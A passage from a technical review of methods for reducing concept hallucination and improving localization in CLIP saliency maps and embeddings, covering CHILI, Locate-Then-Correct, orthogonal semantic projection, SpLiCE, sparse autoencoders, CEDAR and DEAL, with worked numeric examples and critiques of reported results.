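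Schrodi and colleagues tested part of this explanation with images of handwritten digits that varied in colour, thickness and other attributes. They changed how many attributes the captions mentioned without changing the images, then changed the captions of real photographs in a similar way. In both settings, they traced the modality gap and a bias towards objects to information missing from the captions. They didn't test whether this missing information also makes CLIP give high scores to absent parts. They also didn't find that pretrained models with less object bias were necessarily better at recognizing attributes.

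*RA-ClipScore* (2026) proposes two causes in the design of CLIP. The first is the softmax in the training loss, which lowers the probability of other texts when it raises one, so a dominant attribute may suppress others that are also in the image. This could explain low scores for concepts that are present, which Kazmierczak and colleagues also count as hallucination. But SigLIP models, which are trained without a softmax across texts, still failed on most images in Liu and colleagues' test. The second proposed cause is that a single vector for the whole image can't hold much detail about particular regions. This looks less like a firm limit because Liu and colleagues improved a model with further training while still using only one vector per image.

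### How CHILI divides the score

Kazmierczak and colleagues designed CHILI (Concept Hallucination Inhibition via Localized Interpretability) for concept bottleneck models, to correct for hallucination without retraining CLIP. It starts from the additive decomposition described in the previous section. For each attention head and phrase, the contributions of the patches form a small map A. CHILI divides this map into three parts, which represent high-norm artefacts, the object and its context.

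The first step removes isolated spikes. A median filter replaces each patch's value with the median of the 3 × 3 block around it, and what the filter takes away becomes the artefact part:

A_artefact = A − f(A)

where f(A) is the filtered map. If one patch of sky has a value of 0.05 and its eight neighbours have values close to 0.01, the filter reduces it to about 0.01 and assigns the remaining 0.04 to the artefact part. The filter is meant to catch high-norm tokens, whose position on the map means little.

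However, the filter doesn't use token norms, and a small concept can produce the same pattern as an artefact. The median of nine values is the fifth largest, so a bright spot that fills fewer than five patches of a block disappears. The filter would treat a heron's beak that covers only one or two patches as noise.

The second step gives each head h in layer l a weight, using a probing set of images in which someone or something has marked the concepts. For each image in the training set, Kazmierczak and colleagues randomly selected one concept that was present and took its mask G. They turned the head's filtered map into a second mask M by keeping the patches whose values were above the map's mean. The weight is the average, over all probing images, of

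1 − exp(−α × IoU(M, G))

Here α is a constant whose value the paper doesn't report. A head with no overlap gets a weight of 0, and a head that always overlaps well gets a weight close to 1.

The last step divides each filtered map in proportion to its head's weight w:

A_object = w × f(A)

A_context = (1 − w) × f(A)

Adding these over all heads and layers gives an object map and a context map. Adding up the patch values in each map gives an object score and a context score.

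In the earlier example with two heads and three patches, head A contributed 0.05, 0.01 and 0.00 from the heron, water and reeds, and head B contributed 0.01, 0.02 and 0.06. Suppose that α is 5, that head A's mask always has an IoU of 0.5 with the concept, and that head B's always has an IoU of 0.1. Their weights are then 1 − e^(−2.5) = 0.918 and 1 − e^(−0.5) = 0.393. The example omits the median filter, which needs a larger grid.

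| | Patch 1 (heron) | Patch 2 (water) | Patch 3 (reeds) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original map | 0.060 | 0.030 | 0.060 | 0.150 |
| Object map | 0.050 | 0.017 | 0.024 | 0.090 |
| Context map | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.036 | 0.060 |

Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding. The original map marked the heron and the reeds equally, but the object map marks the heron about twice as strongly as the reeds. CHILI improved the map without using an outline of this heron.

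But the reeds still have an "object" value of 0.024, because the weight applies to a whole head rather than a location. Head B keeps 39.3% of its contribution in every patch, including patches that show only reeds. For the same reason, part of the heron patch's contribution ends up in the context map. Kazmierczak and colleagues define the object part as the activations at locations that overlap the concept. In the example, that definition would assign all of patch 1's contribution, 0.06, to the object and leave 0.09 for the context. CHILI instead assigns 0.090 to the object and 0.060 to the context, even though most of the score came from the background.

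### Why reweighting heads can help

The object score can still detect a concept better than the full CLIP score. If we replace the heron photograph with a picture of a dense reed bed that contains no heron, head A's total contribution might fall to 0.02 and head B's might rise to 0.14.

| | Head A | Head B | Full score | Object score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron among some reeds | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.090 |
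| Dense reeds, no heron | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.073 |

The full score ranks the picture without a heron higher, which is a hallucination. The object score ranks the two correctly because the extra reeds count for less than half as much. But if head B contributed 0.19, the second picture's object score would be 0.093 and the order would be wrong again, because CHILI reduces the influence of context heads without removing it.

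Once the weights are fixed, the object score no longer depends on where the evidence is, because each head's patches are added up after filtering and multiplied by one number. Moving head B's contribution from the reeds to the heron would change the object map but leave the object score at 0.090.

CHILI separates the heads more clearly when α is small, but it then assigns nearly all of the score to the context. With α = 1, the weights of heads A and B would be 0.393 and 0.095, a ratio of about four to one. With α = 20, they would be almost 1 and 0.865, and the object map would be nearly the same as the filtered original.

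Heads unrelated to a concept still get some weight. Suppose a head's mask covers half the image and the concept covers a quarter, with no relation between the two. They overlap on about one eighth of the image and together cover five eighths, so the IoU is 0.2. At α = 5, this gives the head a weight of 0.63. For small concepts, even useful heads get low weights. If a beak fills 2% of the image and lies entirely within a mask that covers half the image, the IoU is only 0.04 and the weight is 0.18.

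The formula also gives more weight to consistent heads. A head with an IoU of 0.5 on every image gets a weight of 0.918, while one that alternates between 1 and 0 gets 0.497, although both have the same average IoU. This suits CHILI because a head that sometimes marks something other than the concept isn't a reliable sign that the concept is present.

Kazmierczak and colleagues write the complete CLIP score as the object score plus the context score plus a remainder, which holds the starting class token and the MLP contributions. This equation leaves out the artefact part. The object and context maps add up to the filtered map, not the original one, so the full equation should be

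s = s_object + s_context + s_artefact + remainder

The artefact part has its own score in the experiments, so the omission seems to be a mistake in the printed equation rather than in the method.

### How well the object score detects a concept

To test CHILI, Kazmierczak and colleagues went back to the images of the first class and tried to separate those with the concept from those without it. They measured the result with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

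| Score used | MonumAI | ImageNet | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsplit map | 0.550 | 0.495 | 0.485 |
| Artefact part | 0.548 | 0.495 | 0.487 |
| Locate-Then-Correct | 0.555 | 0.566 | 0.532 |
| CHILI's object part | 0.587 | 0.596 | 0.533 |

CHILI had the highest value on all three datasets, improving on the unsplit map by 0.037 to 0.101, but its results are still close to chance. It ordered about 60 of every 100 pairs correctly on ImageNet, where it did best, and only about 53 on CUB. Its object score is therefore an unreliable way to tell whether, for example, a beak is visible.

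Kazmierczak and colleagues describe CHILI's detection ability as significantly higher, but they report no error ranges for these averages. With only nine or ten tests per dataset, one unusual concept could noticeably change the result. The difference of 0.001 between CHILI and Locate-Then-Correct on CUB is too small to mean anything.

The test may be especially hard for CHILI because much of the misleading evidence comes from the object itself. For "long tail", the context includes the rest of the bird. An attention head that responds to whole birds will often overlap with the masks of large parts such as the belly or wings, so it gets a considerable weight. It then still raises the "long tail" score when the tail is out of the frame. CHILI should be better at reducing the influence of a background that is clearly separate from the object, but this test doesn't measure that because it compares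 images of the same class.

The artefact part performed almost exactly like the unsplit map. Kazmierczak and colleagues conclude that the high-norm tokens contain information that isn't tied to a specific location and tends to cause hallucination, but acknowledge that it is difficult to tell what these tokens store. Since the filter also moves fine detail into the artefact part, the result can't be attributed to high-norm tokens alone.

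These figures come from the October 2025 preprint of *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, which *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published in January 2026. The Institut Polytechnique de Paris lists a shorter abstract, which describes CHILI only as disentangling image embeddings and omits the original claim that it localizes the pixels of a concept. Another listing of the journal article includes that claim, so the omission may not indicate a change in the results.

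### Locate-Then-Correct

Yeo and colleagues' method, Locate-Then-Correct (LTC), compares CLIP's correct and wrong predictions on Waterbirds to find which attention heads are associated with the bird and which with the background. They designed it for classification tasks with a known misleading attribute, such as the background.

For each image whose background doesn't suit the bird, LTC finds the head that contributes most to the margin between the two classes. It then calculates how often each head comes first among the images CLIP classifies correctly and among those it gets wrong. Suppose head A comes first in 70% of the correct cases and 20% of the wrong ones, while head B comes first in 10% and 60%. The difference is 50 percentage points for each, in opposite directions. LTC treats head A as a target head, which carries information about the bird, and head B as a spurious head. To filter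 out noise, LTC requires the difference to exceed 1/n, where n is the number of heads that came first at least once. With five such heads, the threshold would be 20 points.

LTC corrects the two kinds of head in different ways. It replaces the output of each spurious head with its average over the dataset. It strengthens the target heads using text. GPT-4o lists visual differences between the classes, and each pair of features gives a direction u, the difference between their two text embeddings scaled to length 1. The target head's output z then becomes

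z + (z · u) u

This doubles the part of z that points along u and leaves the rest unchanged. The projection therefore amplifies evidence about the class rather than removing the background. The quality of that evidence depends on the features. One example pair from Yeo and colleagues, "water background" and "land background", would strengthen the cue that misleads CLIP.

The table compares worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, in percent. Roboshot is an earlier method that uses a language model to identify helpful and harmful features, then strengthens the helpful ones in the complete image embedding and projects the harmful ones out of it.

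| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged CLIP | 49.7 | 44.5 | 50.3 |
| Removing heads chosen with TextSpan | 62.3 | 61.8 | 58.7 |
| Roboshot | 57.5 | 70.5 | 60.7 |
| LTC, averaging spurious heads only | 62.5 | 51.8 | 60.5 |
| LTC, strengthening target heads only | 67.3 | 72.9 | 69.7 |
| LTC, both | 73.3 | 74.6 | 71.3 |
| LTC applied to random heads | 36.9 | 15.2 | 43.1 |

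The poor results with random heads show that LTC's choice of heads matters. Most of the improvement came from strengthening the target heads, which carry the evidence for the object. In ViT-L/14, this step alone raised accuracy by 28.4 points, compared with 7.3 points for averaging the spurious heads alone to remove the context.

Selecting heads from the right images was essential for the smallest model, ViT-B/16. When Yeo and colleagues used all the Waterbirds images instead of only those with unsuitable backgrounds, its worst-group accuracy fell from 73.3% to about 15%, because LTC misclassified spurious heads as target heads and strengthened them. The two larger models' accuracy hardly changed. The list of features also affected accuracy. Across three lists, ViT-H/14 averaged 66.7%, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points.

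LTC also reduced gender bias. In a set of generated pictures of people at work, ViT-B/16's accuracy on the ten most affected occupations differed between genders by an average of 74 points, and LTC reduced this to 10. It helped much less on CounterAnimal, a set of real photographs of animals in common and unusual habitats, where accuracy on the unusual habitats rose by between 0.2 and 1.1 points across the three models. For this test, Yeo and colleagues reused the spurious heads they had found on Waterbirds, and the model had to choose from a thousand classes instead of two.

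Kazmierczak and colleagues don't explain how they adapted LTC for their detection test. A test of whether a cat's tail is visible has no obvious equivalent of an unsuitable background. LTC's AUROC of 0.532 to 0.566 is therefore weak evidence of how well it corrects the classification errors it was designed to correct.

Another approach removes context from the whole embedding, without choosing attention heads. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (Zhao et al., 2026) splits CLIP embeddings into concepts and removes those that describe the background. This raised worst-group accuracy by 22.6% on a common dataset for testing whether models rely on the background.

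### The cost of masks and labels

CHILI doesn't train CLIP, but it needs a mask for one concept in every image of the probing set, and drawing these masks by hand takes a lot of work. A detector can supply boxes instead, as on CUB, but a box around a long, thin tail also contains a lot of background. CHILI then gives extra weight to heads that mark this background. Anyone with a detector that can find the tail could also use it directly to check for the tail, though CHILI would still be useful for finding out what CLIP's own score depends on.

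LTC needs fewer annotations. It requires the class and background of each image, but no outlines, and it could find good heads with as little as 20% of the labelled images. When CLIP predicted the backgrounds itself, worst-group accuracy stayed at 75.5% for ViT-L/14 and 73.7% for ViT-H/14, but fell to 61.8% for ViT-B/16. However, LTC requires someone to know in advance that the background is the problem. CHILI doesn't, because it treats everything outside the concept's mask as context.

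A third approach trains the classifier to locate concepts. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) reports that concept bottleneck models built without human labels often rely on unrelated regions. Its model assigns each concept a prototype, a learned representation of what the concept looks like, and uses information from large pretrained models to tie the prototype to the correct image region. This may locate concepts better, but it creates a new classifier and doesn't separate the parts of an existing CLIP score.

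### Heads with more than one role

CHILI gives each head a single weight, which it uses for every image and concept. A head that responds to colour may help to find "yellowish belly" but be useless for "long pointed beak", and its weight is an average over both. Separate weights for each concept would solve this but would require many more masks.

Even for a single concept, one head can respond to different things. A head that responds to long, thin shapes may mark the heron's legs in one photograph and the reeds in another. A fixed weight on that head cannot keep the legs and discard the reeds. Kazmierczak and colleagues assumed that each head has only one role and ignored the effects of heads on later layers. They give both simplifications as possible reasons why the separation remained incomplete.

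The association between bird and background, for which Yeo and colleagues found a separate head, doesn't fit the division into object and context. To tell this head apart from one that represents only the background, they repeated their search in ViT-B/16 with the background as the class to predict, and found a different head from the one that had caused the mistakes about birds. Removing the new head made CLIP much worse at recognizing backgrounds, while removing the original one had a smaller effect. The original head also mattered little when CLIP had to name the bird and the background together, as in "a photo of a landbird on ocean". They found no separate heads of this kind for gender and occupation.

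An association head's map for "landbird" marked both the bird and its surroundings. Such a map could overlap well with masks of the bird, so CHILI could give the head a high weight even though it is one of the sources of the error. Splitting the heads into smaller units, such as the neuron-head pairs that Bu and Gandelsman used for ResNet models, might help, but CHILI would then need to estimate weights for many more units.

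## Separating one concept from another

A saliency map for "cat" often highlights a dog, because CLIP gives the two words similar text vectors, so an image region that matches one partly matches the other. In *Disentangling Hallucinations*, Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026) compared the text embeddings of every pair of the 1,000 ImageNet classes (499,500 pairs). The average cosine similarity was 0.59 and the lowest was 0.10, so no two class names had perpendicular embeddings. The highest was 1.00, presumably because some classes share a name, such as "crane".

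Most of these pairs are barely related, so an average of 0.59 suggests that all the embeddings share a large component. CLIP Surgery and the token decomposition map reduce its effect by subtracting an average over many classes. The subtraction doesn't remove what "cat" shares with "dog" but not with "teapot". To remove that as well, researchers have tried cleaning the text vector, splitting the image embedding into distinct concepts, and retraining the encoders.

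### How one concept leaks into another's map

Let a be the text vector for "cat" and b the text vector for "dog", both of length 1, and let c be their cosine. The vector b then splits into a part along a and a part perpendicular to it:

b = c a + b⊥

If a map depends linearly on the text vector, it splits in the same way:

V(dog) = c V(cat) + V(b⊥)

If the text embeddings for "dog" and "cat" have a cosine similarity of 0.8, the map for "dog" contains the map for "cat" at 80% strength. Bilgiç and colleagues call this "cat" component the ghost signal.

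The equation is exact for a map of dot products between patches and text, but only approximate for methods that set negative values to zero, such as LeGrad and the method of Chefer, Gur and Wolf. It also doesn't determine how bright the cat will be on the "dog" map, because V(b⊥) can be negative over the cat and cancel part of the ghost signal.

To check the prediction, Bilgiç and colleagues made maps for absent concepts and correlated the amount of heat with the cosine between the absent concept and the one in the image. The correlation was positive for all five methods, ranging from 0.18 for Chefer, Gur and Wolf's to 0.35 for Grad-CAM. Even a correlation of 0.35 accounts for only about 12% of the variation, so other causes must matter more, although Bilgiç and colleagues conclude that the cosine directly controls hallucination.

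The leak is also present in the CLIP score itself. A photograph of a cat scores higher for "dog" than a photograph of a teapot does, because of the cat. Heat on the cat therefore accurately explains the "dog" score. Removing that heat produces a map of what matches "dog" better than "cat". This may be what the reader wants to know, but the score doesn't measure it.

### Cleaning the query

Bilgiç and colleagues' method, orthogonal semantic projection (OSP), subtracts from the target concept's text vector whatever it shares with a set of distractors, which are other concepts that might be confused with the target. It then rescales the remainder to length 1 and passes it to an ordinary saliency method. The image encoder stays the same, and the extra calculation takes a few milliseconds.

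With "cat" as the only distractor and a cosine of 0.8, the cleaned query for "dog" is

r = (b − 0.8a) / 0.6

The divisor, 0.6, is the length of b − 0.8a, which equals √(1 − 0.8²). Suppose one patch has the vector a, another has the vector b, and a third lies halfway between them, like a patch of brown fur that could belong to either animal. Their dot products with the two queries are as follows.

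| Patch | Original "dog" query | Cleaned "dog" query |
|---|---|---|
| Pure cat | 0.80 | 0 |
| Halfway between | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Pure dog | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The cat disappears from the map, and the dog remains at 60% of its former value. The brown fur loses two thirds of its value, although fur is real evidence for a dog. Cats and dogs share fur, paws and four legs, and the subtraction reduces these shared features along with any misleading resemblance. The cleaned map therefore highlights whatever distinguishes a dog from a cat, perhaps the snout, more than the animal as a whole.

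The loss grows as the concepts get closer. At a cosine of 0.95, the remainder has a length of only 0.31, so even a pure dog patch would score 0.31. Rescaling such a short vector to length 1 also multiplies any noise in it by more than three.

When there are several distractors, OSP removes them one at a time using orthogonal matching pursuit. Each round, it picks the distractor whose dot product with what remains of the text vector is largest in absolute value, and adds it to the chosen set. It then projects the original text vector onto the span of the chosen distractors and subtracts that projection from the original to get the new remainder. After a fixed number of rounds, the remainder is perpendicular to every chosen distractor.

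### Choosing the distractors

Bilgiç and colleagues built four lists of distractors. One contained the names of the other ImageNet classes in the test set, and another added related terms from WordNet, a database of word meanings. The other two came from language models. For their main results, they had Gemini 3 Flash write 40 concepts per class: 15 that look similar, 15 that often appear in the same photographs, five broader categories and five narrower ones.

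The choice of distractors determines what the map can show. If "reeds" is a distractor for "heron", the map loses evidence from the reeds, whether or not CLIP used it to identify the heron. Distractors narrower than the target are also risky. A tabby is a cat, so subtracting "tabby" from "cat" removes part of the target.

OSP ignores distractors whose cosine with the target exceeds a threshold, to avoid deleting the target itself. Synonyms that passed this filter lowered mIoU by 1.33 points on average, so the WordNet list leaves synonyms out. But the filter also discards the concepts most easily confused with the target. For LeGrad on CLIP with the Gemini list, the threshold was 0.6, so OSP would not use "cat" as a distractor for "dog" in the example above, where their cosine is 0.8. Raising the threshold above 0.9 often suppressed absent concepts more strongly, but Bilgiç and colleagues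 chose settings that also preserved the map of the real object.

### What the scores show

The main test uses the 4,276 ImageNet images with outlined objects. For each image, Bilgiç and colleagues made one map for the correct class and one for a random class not in the image. The table shows how well each map overlapped the object, before and after OSP with the Gemini list. AttentionCAM multiplies attention by its gradient, as Chefer, Gur and Wolf do, but uses only the last layer.

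| Method on CLIP | mIoU, correct class | mIoU, absent class | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeGrad | 58.7 → 61.3 | 40.9 → 40.7 | 79.6 → 80.6 |
| Chefer, Gur and Wolf | 48.7 → 51.3 | 44.9 → 43.0 | 77.6 → 80.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 44.7 → 51.4 | 33.8 → 34.2 | 65.4 → 71.8 |
| AttentionCAM | 40.1 → 48.0 | 33.3 → 36.6 | 52.7 → 67.7 |

The AUROC here pools the pixels of both maps, so it is the probability that an object pixel on the correct map has a higher value than a pixel from the background or from anywhere on the absent class's map. The AUROC rose for every method, but mainly for the weaker ones. Maps for absent classes hardly faded. Their average mIoU across the nine combinations of method and model went from 40.1 to 40.3, so the improvement came mostly from better maps of objects that were present.

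Some of the gain in mIoU may come from OSP's cut-off for turning heatmaps into masks, which was tuned for each method and list. The baseline scores don't change with the cut-off. AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off, so it is the better evidence.

The results of LeGrad, the strongest of these methods on CLIP, depend on the list of distractors. With ImageNet class names as distractors, LeGrad's mIoU for the correct class fell from 58.7 to 55.3 and its AUROC from 79.6 to 77.5. On COCO, a dataset of scenes with several objects, three of the four lists lowered its AUROC. The settings came from a search on only 20 images.

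This is a weak test of the cat-and-dog problem because the absent classes are chosen at random, and a random class is seldom close to the right one. A test on object parts is closer to the problem, since "ear" and "muzzle" name different regions of one animal. In that test, Bilgiç and colleagues used at most four other concepts as distractors, and OSP raised mIoU from 48.3 to 52.1 for LeGrad and from 43.4 to 51.1 for CHILI. CHILI separates object from context in the image embedding, so this separation can be combined with OSP.

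OSP didn't make the maps less faithful in a test that inserted and removed pixels in order of their heat and scored the results with the original text vectors. The gap between the insertion and removal scores grew from 3.96 to 5.08 for Grad-CAM and stayed at 6.6 for LeGrad.

In a study with 200 participants, people also guessed more accurately which object a map was about when OSP had been applied to it. They chose between two objects in the image and "None of them". But the distractor lists contained only those two objects and one absent object, so the maps were tailored to almost exactly the choice that participants faced. OSP may help less when a reader has a different question about the map.

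### Writing the image embedding as a list of words

Another approach keeps the query unchanged and breaks the image embedding down into concepts. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) approximates the image embedding as a weighted sum of a few word embeddings. The weights are fitted together, so a word gets weight only if it improves the approximation alongside the other words. If each word were compared with the embedding separately, an image of a dog would score well for "dog", "cat", "wolf" and "pet".

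SpLiCE takes its vocabulary from image captions. It first removes terms that are too similar, so that no two have a cosine above 0.9, and then keeps the 10,000 most common single words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases. It also subtracts the average image embedding from the image and the average concept embedding from the words, because CLIP places images and texts in different regions of the shared space. It then looks for weights w that minimize

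‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ Σⱼ wⱼ, with every wⱼ ≥ 0

Here z is the centred image embedding and the columns of C are the centred word vectors. The first term keeps the weighted sum of the word vectors close to z. The second penalises each weight in proportion to its size, so most weights become exactly zero. In practice, 5 to 20 concepts remain.

Suppose the vocabulary contains only "cat" and "dog", whose vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.8, and the image embedding equals the "dog" vector. Comparing the image with each word separately gives 1 for "dog" and 0.8 for "cat". With λ = 0.25, SpLiCE gives "dog" a weight of 0.75 and "cat" a weight of 0. Once "dog" is in the sum, adding "cat" would increase the sparsity penalty by more than it would reduce the reconstruction error.

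Bhalla and colleagues rule out negative weights because they are hard to interpret. A weight of −0.3 on "tiger" doesn't describe anything visible. Allowing negative weights made the reconstruction slightly closer but added concepts that weren't in the picture.

The best test of whether a concept is separate from others is to remove it and measure what else changes. Bhalla and colleagues set the weights for "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero in the embeddings of celebrity portraits, then classified the edited embeddings. With text prompts, accuracy fell from 88% to 69% for detecting glasses, but only from 97% to 96% for classifying gender. With trained classifiers, it fell by 29 points for glasses and 4 points for gender. The information about glasses was therefore mostly separate from the information about gender.

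The method assumes that CLIP's embedding combines concepts by addition. As a rough check, Bhalla and colleagues put two pictures in opposite corners of a blank image. The best weighted sum of the two pictures' separate embeddings had a cosine similarity of about 0.76 with the embedding of the combined image. Addition is therefore a usable approximation, but it doesn't fully account for the combined embedding.

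The word lists also miss part of the original embeddings. Embeddings rebuilt from the lists classified images almost as well as the originals in several tests, but their cosine similarity to the originals was often no higher than that of embeddings rebuilt from a random vocabulary. Bhalla and colleagues attribute the missing part to non-semantic aspects of the image. Some of it may be content that the vocabulary can't express, since adding the names of ImageNet's animal species improved accuracy considerably.

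SpLiCE lists the concepts for the whole image and does not produce a map. It can show that CLIP's embedding contains "dog" and "grass", but finding the patches responsible requires another method.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns its own vocabulary instead of starting from words. It is a small network that rebuilds an embedding from a few active units, called latents:

z = TopK( ReLU( E(x − b) + e ) )

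x̂ = Dz + b

The encoder matrix E turns the embedding x into a vector of latent values, usually several times as long as x. TopK keeps the K largest and sets the rest to zero. Each column of the decoder matrix D is the direction that one latent adds to the embedding, and b and e are learned offsets. Training makes x̂ close to x. Because only a few latents can be active at once, each one tends to specialize. To name a latent, researchers find the word whose text embedding is closest to its column of D.

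An autoencoder applied to the image embedding gives a list of active latents. If it is applied to every patch token, it also gives a map for each latent, because each latent has a value at every patch. A latent named "dog" would have its own map without a text query. Training an autoencoder on patch tokens doesn't solve the problems with the tokens. They can still hold information from elsewhere in the image, and a map from the last layer of a class-token model would show what the tokens contain rather than what CLIP used.

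Mahajan, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *TEVI*, tested how separate the latents can be, using images of handwritten digits with known attributes. The images covered 26 attribute values, including values for colour, thickness and swelling. They built an autoencoder with 26 latents and fixed each decoder column to the text embedding of one value. The "swelling" latent separated swollen digits from the rest almost perfectly and had no relation to colour or size. When they set the three thickness latents to zero, accuracy at identifying thickness from the edited embeddings fell close to chance, while accuracy for the other attributes stayed nearly as high as before.

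Photographs have no complete list of attributes, so TEVI learns which latents to keep. A small network reads the caption's embedding and produces a mask m with a value between 0 and 1 for each latent. The edited image embedding is

x̂ = D(z ⊙ m) + b

where ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. If the caption mentions only the dog, the mask should keep the dog latents and shrink those for the sofa. Mahajan and colleagues trained the mask with the usual contrastive loss, fine-tuning the text encoder at the same time and leaving the image encoder and autoencoder unchanged.

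The TEVI paper tested the mask on 1,061 photographs whose captions named two objects, editing each embedding once for each object. The edited embedding was closer to the object it had been edited for than to the other in 79.4% of cases, compared with 55.6% for a mask on the raw embedding dimensions, without an autoencoder, and 50% for guessing. This is good evidence that the latents separate objects better than CLIP's own dimensions do. Since both objects were in the picture, the test doesn't show how TEVI handles a request for something absent.

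Better separation did little to help TEVI find the right caption for an image. On a set of photographs with long descriptions, TEVI was correct 24.5% of the time, compared with 24.3% without the autoencoder and 20.4% for unmodified CLIP. TEVI also returns one edited embedding for the whole image and no map. Mahajan and colleagues suggest extracting concepts from patches next, and say that scaling the method to models trained on billions of images is an open problem.

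### Rotating the embedding instead of enlarging it

Kubaty, Marszałek and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conceptualizing Embeddings* that the extra latents may be unnecessary. They think CLIP's dimensions look mixed because they point in unhelpful directions, not because there are too few of them. Their method, CEDAR, learns a rotation U of the embedding space. It rotates each embedding, keeps the k largest coordinates, rotates back and measures how much the result differs from the original. Minimizing this difference favors a rotation that concentrates each image's content in a few coordinates. CEDAR then names each new axis after the text with the closest embedding.

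After a rotation, the full set of coordinates still reproduces the embedding exactly. But the new axes are always at right angles, so they can't each match one of several related concepts whose directions are closer together. If "dog" is one axis and "cat" has a cosine of 0.8 with it, "cat" can't be another axis. A unit vector for "cat" would have a coordinate of 0.8 on the "dog" axis, with a remainder of length 0.6 along the other axes, so a cat would still activate "dog". Centring the embeddings, as CEDAR does, probably lowers these cosines but is unlikely to bring them all to zero.

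At equal reconstruction error, CEDAR needed about as many active coordinates as the autoencoders when the error was large, and more when it was small. With 25% of the variance unexplained, it needed 11.5 on average, while the best autoencoder needed 4.2. With 35% unexplained, the figures were 2.7 and 1.6.

The evidence that CEDAR's axes stand for distinct concepts is mainly example images and small user studies. One axis, named "lure", responded most to pictures of fishing. In a study using eight images, 23 participants preferred CEDAR's word lists to those of a recent autoencoder. These results suggest that the labels fit the images, but only an experiment like the one with the glasses could show whether changing one axis affects the other concepts.

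For CLIP, CEDAR works on the class token and outputs a list. Kubaty and colleagues also applied it to each visual token of BLIP, a model that can write captions. They used the resulting coordinates to generate captions, though they could have used them as maps.

### Training the maps apart

Li, Ma and Peng (2024) observed that CLIP's maps for different features of one animal, such as "floppy ears" and "white chest" for a foxhound, often mark the same region or the background. Their method, DEAL (Disentangle and Localize), fine-tunes both of CLIP's encoders to make the maps differ, without using any outlines of the features.

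GPT-3.5 first lists visual features for each class. During training, DEAL makes a map g for the class name and for each of its K features, using Chefer, Gur and Wolf's method for vision transformers and Grad-CAM for ResNets. It adds two terms to the usual contrastive loss:

loss = contrastive loss − λ Σ_{j≠k} Dist( g(Cⱼ), g(Cₖ) ) + γ Dist( (1/K) Σₖ g(Cₖ), g(class) )

Dist measures the distance between two maps, for example as the sum of absolute differences, and λ and γ set the weight of each term. The first new term favors feature maps that differ from one another, and the second penalizes any difference between their average and the map for the class.

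For example, a heron image might have three patches, showing the head, the water and the legs, and a class map of (0.5, 0, 0.5). If "long beak" marks only the head and "thin legs" only the legs, their maps are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The distance between them is 2 and their average equals the class map, which is ideal. If "long beak" marked only the water instead, the maps would be just as far apart, but their average would differ from the class map by 1, a mismatch the second term is meant to prevent.

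However, the distance and the average would both stay the same if the maps were swapped, with "long beak" on the legs and "thin legs" on the head. The contrastive loss wouldn't necessarily correct the swap either, because it uses one sentence that contains all the features. Where each feature ends up depends largely on what CLIP had already learned.

Li, Ma and Peng evaluate DEAL with two measures of their own. "Disentanglability" is the first new term of the loss, calculated on test images and rescaled to between 0 and 1. "Localizability" measures how quickly the score for the feature rises as pixels are added to a blurred image in the map's order. This is closer to what this report calls a test of faithfulness, since it doesn't compare maps with outlines. The table gives results for ViT-B/32 on ImageNet, with accuracy based on the average score of each class's features.

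| Version | Disentanglability | Localizability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.361 | 0.633 | 63.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.323 | 0.618 | 68.9% |
| DEAL without the separation term | 0.354 | 0.657 | 60.4% |
| DEAL without the agreement term | 0.702 | 0.623 | 62.7% |
| DEAL | 0.397 | 0.673 | 70.8% |

The version without the agreement term had by far the most distinct maps, but it was worse than the original CLIP on both localizability and accuracy, so distinctness is not evidence that the maps are correct. DEAL's improvement in distinctness is also unsurprising, because it was trained to increase it.

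Comparisons with outlines of real parts are more convincing. On 299 bird images with outlines of parts such as the beak, DEAL raised the mIoU of ViT-B/32's maps from 10.5 to 15.7, while ordinary fine-tuning left it at 10.2. On a larger set covering 40 kinds of part, DEAL raised it from 8.8 to 12.7. These improvements suggest that CLIP had learned enough about parts to locate most features roughly. The mIoU scores are still low, so the maps are far from outlining parts accurately.

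Forcing two features' maps apart can also hide evidence that the features share. DEAL's list for the bald eagle includes both "large, hooked beak" and "yellow feet and beak". Both scores should depend on the beak, so two faithful maps would both mark it, but the separation term penalizes this overlap. The same problem arises when one feature describes a part's colour and another its shape. If CLIP uses the eagle's white head as evidence for every feature on the list, readers would want to see that fault, but training on the maps may conceal it instead of correcting it.

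The rise in localizability is some evidence against mere concealment, since pixels chosen by the new maps raised the feature scores faster. A more direct test would be to cover the beak and check whether only the scores that name it fall. Even if DEAL passed, its maps would explain the retrained model, not the original CLIP. One pass through ImageNet takes 8 hours and 6 minutes with DEAL, compared with 4 hours and 6 minutes for ordinary fine-tuning.

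### Written words

CLIP also confuses objects with their written names. In a typographic attack, for example, someone sticks a note reading "iPad" on an apple, and CLIP's prediction shifts towards "iPad". Choosing other words as distractors doesn't solve this, because the query "iPad" fits both the device and the note.

Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, first examined how closely reading and seeing are connected in CLIP. They used only its image encoder to match photographs with pictures of written class names. The encoder matched 15.6% of scenes and 10.6% of ImageNet images with the right name, where chance is below 0.3%, so it links written words to what they mean. But CLIP also matched pictures of 20,000 nonsense strings with the same strings entered as text 61.8% of the time. Most of these strings were almost certainly not in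 its training data, which suggests that it can recognize letters without relying on meaning.

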